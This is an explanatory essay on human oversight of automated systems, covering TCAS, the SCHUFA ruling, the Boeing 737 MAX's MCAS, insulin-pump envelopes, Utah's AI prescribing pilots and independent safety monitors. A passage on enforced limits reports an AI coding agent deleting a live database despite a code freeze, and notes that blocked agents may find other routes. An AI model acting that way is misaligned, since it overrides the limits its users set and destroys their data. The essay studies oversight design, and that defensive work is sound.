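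The collision-avoidance system TCAS gives two aircraft coordinated instructions, which depend on both crews following them. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller working at the Zurich control centre was covering two workstations, with some equipment down for maintenance, and noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, who had no display showing what TCAS had advised and repeated the instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

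Germany's accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the TCAS advisory. They also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction pilots should follow if TCAS and a controller disagreed. The crew followed the controller rather than the machine, so this was not automation bias.

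In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. A later version of TCAS is also better at reversing its advice if one of the aircraft doesn't comply.

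Making this advice compulsory is sensible because the advisories work as a pair, and neither crew can know what the other will do unless both follow TCAS. A pilot's independent judgment is usually a safeguard, but here it can cause a collision. Two pilots who each chose at random whether to climb or descend would make the same choice half the time.

A pilot who must follow advisories from TCAS, the aircraft's collision avoidance system, is in effect carrying out an automated decision rather than receiving decision support. The same is true of a data-centre technician who must perform every repair the software prescribes. Pilots may refuse an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and they have seconds to decide.

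In 2009 European regulators certified a function on the Airbus A380 that lets the autopilot fly the resolution advisory itself, and Airbus has since offered it on other models. If the autopilot is already engaged, the aircraft climbs or descends without anyone's approval, though the crew can disconnect the autopilot and take over. This is automation, but it changes effective authority less than it seems, because the rules already required pilots to make the same manoeuvre. The practical benefit is that an autopilot doesn't react late or pull too hard.

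### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a machine's output can count as a decision even if another organisation formally makes the final one. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

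The argument mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If only the bank decided, and a bank employee was involved, the restriction might apply to neither company, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank's would not have been solely automated.

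In December 2023 the court rejected this reading and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned that the rejected reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bank often couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to. Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless an exception in Article 22 applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that authorises it with suitable safeguards.

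Under the judgment, authority depends on what people do with an output as well as on who signs. A score probably wouldn't count as a decision if a bank used it as a minor factor alongside income, savings and an interview. The court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a high refusal rate isn't enough to show that a bank does so, since loan officers might have refused the same applicants after looking only at their income. Comparing decisions made with and without the score would be better evidence.

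According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Green and Chen (2019) asked participants to make pretrial decisions from criminal case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that laws that cover only fully automated decisions give companies a reason to say there is a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does. The SCHUFA ruling weakens this incentive, at least where one company produces the score and another relies on it.

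### When does approval work?

Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than whichever was better alone. Combining them reduced performance on tasks that involved making decisions. It also reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, but improved it where the AI wasn't. Approval can therefore still be worth keeping, because a reviewer can improve the outcome if they know something the machine doesn't and have the chance to use it. Four conditions make that more likely.

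The first is that people review few cases. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Part of the difference is probably that a plan contains more to disagree with, but it shows that the same people don't approve everything by reflex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people can't approve every step an agent takes, and recommends placing human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The infusion pump in the earlier example might need a person's approval for a new drug or a large change in rate, and make small corrections within limits that people have set in advance.

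Reviewers also need enough time, and how much they need is easy to estimate before anyone installs the system. Google's cooling software produced 288 sets of settings a day. If an operator needed four minutes to check one properly, reviewing them all would take more than 19 hours. A design that requires approval of each set would need at least three people on eight-hour shifts doing nothing else, and somebody would start approving settings without reading them. Extra staff would not help with a TCAS advisory, which leaves about 35 seconds until the aircraft meet.

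Independent information is the condition designers most easily overlook. A nurse who checks an incubator's proposed target against the skin temperature on its display relies on the same probe as the software. Taking the baby's armpit temperature with a separate thermometer provides an independent check. For choices without a right answer, KIberblick suggests that users write down which way they lean before consulting the agent, then ask it for the best argument for the other side. Nobody has tested whether this would have lowered the 86%, but it would at least leave a record of what the expert thought beforehand.

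*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested an automated second opinion. The trial gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw a reminder of the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors reasoned significantly better than the rest. The traffic light may have prompted them to think harder about doubtful cases, or they may simply have trusted it instead of ChatGPT. If they simply trusted it, they would still be prone to accepting wrong advice whenever all four models made the same mistake.

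Finally, somebody has to measure disagreement with the system's proposals. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion article, recommends treating overrides as a source of learning rather than a sign of inefficiency. That is sensible, but the number of overrides doesn't show whether a pharmacist is careful or careless. To find out, the hospital has to include some proposals it knows are wrong and intercept them before they reach a patient, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. It should also count rejections of good proposals.

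Small tests can be falsely reassuring. If a pharmacist catches all 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. A hospital could get a better estimate by pooling results across its staff, but this could hide one reviewer who approves everything. It would also have to spread the planted errors through the shift, because the testers' results suggest that testing only the first ten prompts of the morning would underestimate the miss rate.

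If a function can't meet these conditions, its designers should assume that the machine's proposals will take effect unchecked, and give the machine the limits, cut-outs and fallback it would need if it acted alone. They can keep the approval step, but they shouldn't count it as a safeguard until somebody has measured which errors it catches.

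## What happened when a simple flight-control rule had more authority than pilots knew?

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a rule in their flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Before the first crash, most of the aircraft's pilots didn't know about the rule, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). By the four-step test, MCAS was automation because engineers had fixed its response in advance and it moved the aircraft's controls without a pilot approving each movement.

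### How the rule worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. The FAA (2020) explains in its review of the aircraft that, in a few unusual situations, the new engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. One such situation is the approach to a stall, when the wings are about to lose lift. MCAS made the column feel heavier by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

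The trigger was the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In the version that airlines first flew, the rule ran as follows:

1. The pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. A sensor on the side of the nose reports an angle of attack above a threshold, which varies with speed.
3. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed and less at high speed.
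4. A pilot can override the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser.
5. When the pilot releases the switch, the rule resets. If the sensor still reports a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moves the stabiliser down again.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between them from flight to flight.

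The fifth step meant that a pilot's correction set up the next push. Each push also moved the stabiliser by a further amount, regardless of where it already was. The limit of 2.5 degrees therefore applied to one activation and not to the total. For n full activations at low speed:

net nose-down movement = (2.5° × n) − the pilots' total correction

In a hypothetical example, a pilot reverses 1.5 degrees of each push. The stabiliser is 1 degree out of place after the first push and correction, and 4 degrees after the fourth, although no single push exceeds the limit. The pilot can also pull back on the column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabiliser. But if the stabiliser moves far enough, the elevator can't counteract it. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two activations without any correction, the column was too heavy to move.

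Pilots could stop the rule from moving the stabiliser by using two cut-out switches to disconnect its electric motor. This formally gave them final authority, but to use it they had to work out that the stabiliser was the problem while several instruments were giving false warnings.

### How its authority grew

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of the rule's development. It is openly critical of Boeing, but it quotes extensively from the company's emails and design documents.

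MCAS originally activated only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall. The maximum movement rose to 2.5 degrees, though its effect on the aircraft did not grow in proportion because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed. At 0.27 degrees a second, a full uninterrupted movement now took about nine seconds instead of two.

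The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. The panel found that Boeing hadn't updated some certification documents to cover the extension to low speeds. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed regulators of the change many times and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because the panel also found that information about MCAS had reached separate FAA groups in fragments.

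Boeing had previously built a more limited MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the stick.

### Four seconds to react

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and would deal with it within four seconds. Much of the safety case depended on this assumption. Because Boeing expected pilots to step in, it rated an unintended activation as only a moderate hazard, not serious enough to require a second sensor.

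The stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten. Boeing had evidence from 2012 that a pilot might take that long to react. In a simulated tight turn, one test pilot, working with a colleague, reacted to a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA. The test was a good reason not to treat four seconds as a safe upper limit, although two pilots are too few to show how common slow reactions are and the test predated the larger stabiliser movement. The international panel also found no studies to support the FAA's own guidance on reaction times.

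A faulty angle-of-attack sensor can set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and cause wrong speed and altitude readings. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing never tested in a simulator how pilots would respond to an unintended MCAS activation combined with all of these effects.

Boeing considered repeated activation. In June 2016, MCAS worked against a test pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, and an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot fighting the system gradually ended up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Boeing's engineers and test pilots judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation. That is correct only if the pilot fully reverses the effect of each activation before the next.

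### What the manuals left out

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model to be able to switch to the 737 MAX without simulator training. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moves the stabiliser automatically. That description was technically accurate, and Boeing points out that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new.

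On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The technical pilot told the agency that the system operated only far outside normal flying conditions. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the technical pilot did.

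Boeing's chief executive later defended leaving MCAS out of the manuals by saying that they should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, not every detail of its systems. That principle is reasonable for a function that pilots will never have to stop, but it doesn't suit MCAS because Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots stopping it.

Boeing also dropped a proposed MCAS warning light. The light was meant to come on when MCAS failed to activate, so it wouldn't have warned of either accident directly, but pilots would at least have learned about MCAS from it. An existing alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors might have been more useful, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display.

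### The two flights

Lion Air's aircraft had a fault before the accident flight. After false speed and altitude warnings on an earlier trip, mechanics fitted a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high, according to Bellamy (2019). On the next flight, the false reading activated MCAS, but the crew used the cut-out switches and landed safely at their destination.

The next crew took off from Jakarta on 29 October with the same sensor. They faced the stick shaker and false speed and altitude readings, and once they retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. It activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. Because the false reading never cleared, MCAS could reset only after a pilot used the trim switch, so the number of activations is evidence that the crew kept resisting. They never used the cut-out switches, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after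 take-off.

Within ten days, Boeing and the FAA told airlines to follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure if this happened again. Neither notice mentioned MCAS. Boeing named it in another message to airlines on 10 November.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019 in clear daylight. One of its angle-of-attack sensors also gave a false high reading. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that the crew reported a "flight control problem" to air traffic control. MCAS activated four times. This crew did use the cut-out switches, but with the motor off they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, which they couldn't do at high speed. They appear to have switched the motor back on to use electric trim, which also reconnected MCAS. It pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

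### Wrong, strong and silent

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) treats accidents like these as examples of a general danger. An automated system can respond correctly to its model of the world when that model is false. If it also has the authority to act forcefully and shows people little of what it is doing or why, they may not understand the problem in time to stop it.

Like the incubator's thermostat with a loose probe, MCAS acted on a false reading. Its response would have been appropriate if the aircraft had really been close to a stall. It could move the stabiliser further than the elevator could counteract. In the terms of Flemisch and colleagues, its authority exceeded its ability, because it relied on one sensor and could not distinguish a steep angle from a broken vane.

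When MCAS moved the stabiliser, a large trim wheel turned beside the pilots. But the wheel also turns when Speed Trim is working normally, and Indonesia's investigators thought that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake MCAS for Speed Trim. Although the cockpit was full of warnings, nothing indicated which system was moving the stabiliser, that it was responding to a false reading, or that it would start again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

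### How much was due to the crews and the maintenance?

Maintenance clearly mattered on the Lion Air aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Xtra Aerospace, the Florida workshop that repaired the sensor, had miscalibrated it, and that the FAA later revoked the workshop's certificate. A proper test after installation would have revealed the error, but investigators couldn't confirm that mechanics had done one correctly. The investigators also criticised Lion Air's record-keeping and its pilots' reporting of faults. Better work at any of these points might well have prevented the first crash, but relying on one sensor would still have been unsafe, because birds and airport equipment also damage these sensors. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

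There is more disagreement about the crews. After the first accident, the FAA inferred from the earlier Lion Air flight that an average crew with no warning could identify the problem and fix it, though one success is weak evidence for that. By contrast, Flightradar24 notes that Ethiopia's investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause of the Ethiopian accident. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments, objecting that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human performance. It agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that a crew who followed the existing procedures could have recovered.

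In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) describes two approaches to such cases. One compares an individual's thinking with a norm, such as the correct checklist, while the other looks at how people and machines together make sense of a situation. The NTSB's objection fits the first approach and is useful for training. The second is more useful to a designer, who can't choose which crew will be flying when a sensor fails. Only one of the three crews who faced a false activation landed safely, and the NTSB found that none of them responded as Boeing had assumed.

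### What the redesign changed

Airlines stopped flying the 737 MAX for about 20 months while Boeing redesigned the software. The table compares the two versions with the tanker's.

| | Air Force tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | At least two | One at a time | Two, which must agree to within 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | One movement per activation | Could repeat after each use of the trim switch | One activation for each high-angle event |
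| Limit on movement | Small enough for pilots to counteract more easily | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on the total | Up to 2.5 degrees in total for each event, and never so far that the column can't control the aircraft |

The 21-degree error in Lion Air's sensor would have exceeded the new 5.5-degree threshold and kept MCAS from activating. Boeing left the maximum for a single activation unchanged, but MCAS can no longer add one push to another, and it now moves the stabiliser back once the angle of attack returns to normal.

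The FAA also abandoned the four-second assumption and required the aircraft to remain safe after any foreseeable stabiliser failure, regardless of how quickly the crew follow a procedure. Pilots now receive training on MCAS, and the sensor-disagreement alert works on every aircraft. In its review, the FAA left airlines' maintenance practices and the effectiveness of pilot training to other organisations.

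### Could a declaration of authority have helped?

A declaration (a written statement of what a function may do and within what limits) would have exposed some of these failures much more readily than others. The dependence on one sensor would have been the easiest to spot, because any accurate list of the rule's inputs would have shown it. Boeing's chief project engineer for the 737 MAX told the committee that when he approved MCAS, he didn't know that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow pilot reaction could be catastrophic. A one-page declaration might have prompted some questions, but it might not have changed the design, because engineers who knew about the sensor had discussed the risk and accepted it.

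Authority that builds up through repeated actions is easier to hide than the authority to act once. Saying that MCAS could move the stabiliser "by up to 2.5 degrees" would have been true but badly misleading. The description would also have needed to give the total that repeated activations could reach and explain what made the rule start again. Any limit on a repeatable action has the same problem. For example, if software may raise an infusion pump's rate by no more than 1 millilitre an hour at a time, five permitted changes can still double it from 5 to 10 millilitres an hour.

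A declaration could have stated that safety depended on pilots reacting within four seconds. A regulator could then have asked for the evidence, and an airline could have asked how its pilots were supposed to do this without knowing about MCAS. But Boeing would still have had to test whether the assumption was true, by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with the false warnings switched on.

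A declaration does least to prevent missing disclosure, because the company that writes it can also leave things out or keep it from pilots. Boeing already had internal documents that described the rule's limits and the ten-second reaction. A declaration can also go out of date. One written before March 2016 would have given the maximum movement as 0.6 degrees, and unless Boeing had revised it, the FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual could have read it carefully and still made the same decision. Even a complete description of the software would not have revealed that the sensor on Lion Air's aircraft read 21 degrees too high, which a mechanic would have had to find with a test fixture.

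## What changes when people approve a class of actions in advance?

When people approve a class of actions in advance, they set limits instead of choosing each action. They watch what the machine does within those limits and withdraw permission if it goes badly. A nurse who approves each change to an infusion pump decides whether this patient should get this dose now, but one who lets software vary the rate between 4 and 6 millilitres an hour decides only that any rate in that range would be safe, perhaps hours before the software sets it. The range is part of the function's envelope, which also includes the conditions under which the permission holds. Car makers call those conditions the operational design domain.

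Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that most disputes about human oversight are about whether people mean approving each action or authorising a class of actions in advance. The article grades actions in software security from L0 to L4. At L2, the machine prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves it. At L3, the machine acts within limits that a person has authorised, while somebody can halt it in real time and audits a sample of its actions afterwards. For example, software might block a suspicious internet address at L3 if the block expires automatically, but need approval at L2 to cut off a company's live server that can't be restored automatically.

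An L2 system depends on an operator who has time to judge each action. An L3 system depends on a supervisor who sets and adjusts the envelope, and on an "accountable owner" who decides which actions can be approved in advance and answers for the results. Ghanem argues that the machine should never change its own envelope, and that each widening should be recorded with the name of the person who made it.

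Five properties of an action determine the highest level that Ghanem would allow: how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly somebody has to act, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs. Reversibility matters most, because a mistake that people can undo quickly is only a cost. Urgency depends on a ratio:

T = time available ÷ time a competent reviewer needs

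If T is below 1, nobody can review the action in time, so people can either approve an envelope in advance or not automate the action.

Ghanem supports the framework with argument but no experiment, and leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "high" harm or "low" reversibility. Ghanem also says that physical systems would need separate treatment because their actions often can't be undone. Insulin pumps are physical systems, and for years they have worked within an envelope of actions approved in advance.

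### An insulin pump that adjusts itself

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. They have to supply it themselves, and too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, is software in an insulin pump that adjusts the supply. In its standard mode it works roughly as follows:

1. A sensor under the skin sends the pump a glucose reading every five minutes.
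2. The software predicts the glucose level 30 minutes ahead.
3. If the prediction is between 112.5 and 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the pump delivers the background rate that the user and a clinician programmed.
4. Above 160 the pump raises the background rate. Below 112.5 it lowers the rate, and below 70 it stops background insulin altogether.
5. If the prediction is above 180, the pump can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour.

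With no earlier insulin still active, the correction dose is:

dose = 0.6 × (predicted glucose − 110) ÷ F, up to 6 units

F is the correction factor, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose. If F is 30 and the predicted level is 200, a full correction would be 90 ÷ 30, or 3 units. The pump gives 60% of that, or 1.8 units, which leaves some room for a wrong prediction.

Ghanem's ratio covers one action at a time, so it doesn't measure the total work of approving every adjustment. If checking a reading took one minute out of the five available, T would be 5, which means there is time to approve each adjustment. But the readings arrive 288 times a day, so checking them all would take almost five hours, some of it in the middle of the night.

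The same pump doesn't treat every dose this way.

| What the pump does | Who decides | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a dose for a meal | The user enters the carbohydrate in the meal and confirms the dose | Decision support |
| Adjusts or stops background insulin | The software, by fixed rules | Automation |
| Gives a correction dose | The software, by fixed rules and within a cap | Automation |
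| Uses a programmed background rate and correction factor | The user and a clinician, in advance | They set part of the envelope |

The division makes sense because a meal dose is large, comes only a few times a day and depends on what is being eaten, which the user knows but the sensor can't detect. Background adjustments are small and frequent, and the sensor readings provide most of the information needed to choose them. Another pump, the iLet from Beta Bionics, also automates meal doses. The user reports whether a meal is usual in size, larger or smaller, and the device calculates the dose and delivers it without asking the user to confirm it.

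Control-IQ users can also change the range of approved actions for part of the day. Its sleep mode targets a narrower glucose range and gives no automatic correction doses. If sensor readings stop for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to the programmed background rate.

Brown and colleagues (2019) tested the system in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. They assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without the automatic adjustments. The Control-IQ group's time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or more than two and a half hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell by about 13 minutes a day relative to the comparison group. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low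 glucose. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the delivery tubing failed, a problem the software can't fix by ordering more insulin.

The trial is good evidence for this envelope, but not for the general claim that envelopes work better than approving each action, because nobody in the comparison group had software proposing a change every five minutes for them to approve. The FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019. In February 2025 it cleared an updated version, Control-IQ+, for adults with type 2 diabetes as well.

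### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is moving in stages from approving each action to approving a class of actions in advance. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some rules for a limited time so companies can test AI under supervision. Its first prescribing pilot, with Doctronic, covers 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of nearly 200 common medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. A later pilot, with Legion, covers only non-controlled psychiatric maintenance drugs, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

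In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) gives the company's description of each stage. The Doctronic column below comes from *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

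| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions | Who releases the prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy | Two physicians approve every prescription, for the first 100 patients | A person |
| 2 | A physician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly, for up to 500 patients | The AI |
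| 3 | Clinicians check a random sample | A physician checks 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation to a physician | The AI |

The AI gains authority over individual prescriptions between the first stage and the second. For Nolla, prescriptions wait for two doctors up to the hundredth patient, but not after that. In the second stage a doctor still reads every case, but the patient may have been using the cream for a week by then. The third stage reduces checking without giving the AI any further authority over individual prescriptions.

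This classification depends on defining the action as issuing a prescription. If the action were the patient receiving the medicine, a pharmacist might still have to dispense it first. But KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that some prescriptions can go directly to the patient.

Doctronic's threshold is less clear. Fortune (2026) reports that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine before the AI handles that category alone. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and review afterwards for the next 1,000. With ten categories, a threshold for each category would require 2,500 reviewed renewals, compared with 250 under a single threshold. It would also prevent the AI from renewing antidepressants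 alone on the basis of reviewed renewals for blood-pressure tablets.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote in April 2026 to recommend suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. State officials refused, pointing out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill decision. That answer is fair for the first stage, but it won't apply in the second, when renewals go out before a physician reviews them.

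To move to its next stage, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Since the pilot began on 5 October 2026, the third stage can't start before 28 December.

These are sensible conditions, but 100 patients are too few to show much about rare harm. If none of them has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. If none of 500 patients has one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. The case for going ahead therefore rests mostly on what doctors already know about acne creams and on the more than 10,000 cases that Nolla tested beforehand.

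Doctors are also more likely to agree with the AI if they see its answer first, so Ghanem wants reviewers to form their own judgment before seeing its recommendation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, offers a more useful comparison. It reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's recommendations as often as with each other, and describes the early errors as generally mild and the system as overcautious.

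Utah has already narrowed one set of pre-approved actions by removing a drug from Doctronic's list. The two contracts differ on who can make such changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the office's director amend the company's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, requires every party to sign an amendment. Read literally, that clause lets the company block tighter limits on itself.

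### Enforced and instructed limits

A limit is enforced if the machine can't exceed it even when its software commands it to, and only instructed if it depends on the software following it. A 6-unit cap on an insulin pump's correction doses is enforced if the part of the pump that drives the motor rejects any larger dose. The cap is only instructed if an AI model controls the motor directly and nothing limits the dose except the line "never give more than 6 units" in the model's instructions.

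Ending Utah's permission for Doctronic would have a similar weakness. The state can terminate the agreement at any time and for any reason, but that would only remove the company's legal protection. The company would probably stop the prescriptions, since it has strong reasons to obey, but the state couldn't switch the system off itself.

An instructed limit can fail even if the software nearly always follows it. If it does so 999 times in 1,000, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 occasions is:

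1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Ghanem describes a 2025 trial of an AI coding platform in which the agent deleted a live database even though the user had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. The company responded by adding technical safeguards rather than relying on instructions. It automatically separated test data from live data, improved its ability to restore deleted data, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

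A single incident shows that an instruction alone may not stop an agent that has the power to act, but not how often agents ignore instructions. Barriers have a weakness too, because an agent blocked on one route to a database may reach it by another. An engineer therefore has to list the routes first, as Wu and colleagues do. Cutting off an agent's internet access closes many routes at once, but it also prevents the agent from doing any useful work online.

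Public descriptions often don't specify which kind of limit a system has. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that clinicians, not the AI, handle any medicine that isn't applied to the skin. The ordering software enforces that limit if it contains only the permitted creams, but not if the list is only in the model's instructions. An inspector could find out by making the model request an antibiotic tablet and checking whether the order goes through.

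The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an official status page, states that "hard stops" prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. It also reports that outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit harm to typical users. Limits on what an AI may prescribe also have to hold against patients who lie to get a drug, so the hard stops matter more than how the AI behaves in conversation.

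### Monitors that hand over to a simpler controller

A cap works well for a single quantity, such as a dose, but less well for an aircraft or a chemical reactor, where a series of individually harmless actions may be dangerous. Engineers can instead let a complicated controller run the machine while an independent monitor tracks what the machine does. If the machine gets too close to danger, the monitor switches to a simpler controller that engineers have been able to check thoroughly.

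*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but nobody has proved it correct, and the other is slow but proven. The computer runs the fast program first and checks whether the items are in order, which is much easier than sorting them. If they aren't, it runs the slow program. Provided the fast program can only rearrange items and not lose them, the user always gets a correctly sorted list, usually at the fast program's speed, and nobody has to understand the fast program to rely on the result.

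A physical machine is harder, because the monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. In a simplified form:

switching point = hard limit − (fastest change × time between checks) − overshoot

Suppose an AI controls an incubator's heater, and a monitor must take over in time to keep the air from exceeding 38 °C. The heater can warm the air by 0.1 °C a minute, so the temperature can rise by 0.5 °C between the monitor's five-minute checks. The hot element adds another 0.3 °C after it switches off. The monitor therefore has to take over at 37.2 °C. If it waited for 38 °C, the air could reach 38.8 °C. Checking every minute would raise the switching point to 37.6 °C and give the AI a wider temperature range to work in.

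The monitor also needs a separate source of information. Control-IQ stops background insulin when it predicts low glucose, but it uses the same sensor for that prediction as for deciding how much insulin to deliver. If the sensor reads too high, the pump may give too much insulin and fail to stop. A finger-prick blood test is independent, but the user has to think of doing one. Google's second cooling system, by contrast, had a separate check in its local control system.

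The simple controller can do little to reverse some actions. If a pump has delivered too much insulin, for example, the patient may need to eat sugar. For such actions, the monitor has to intervene well before the limit, and a low cap on each dose helps more than a fast switch to the simple controller.

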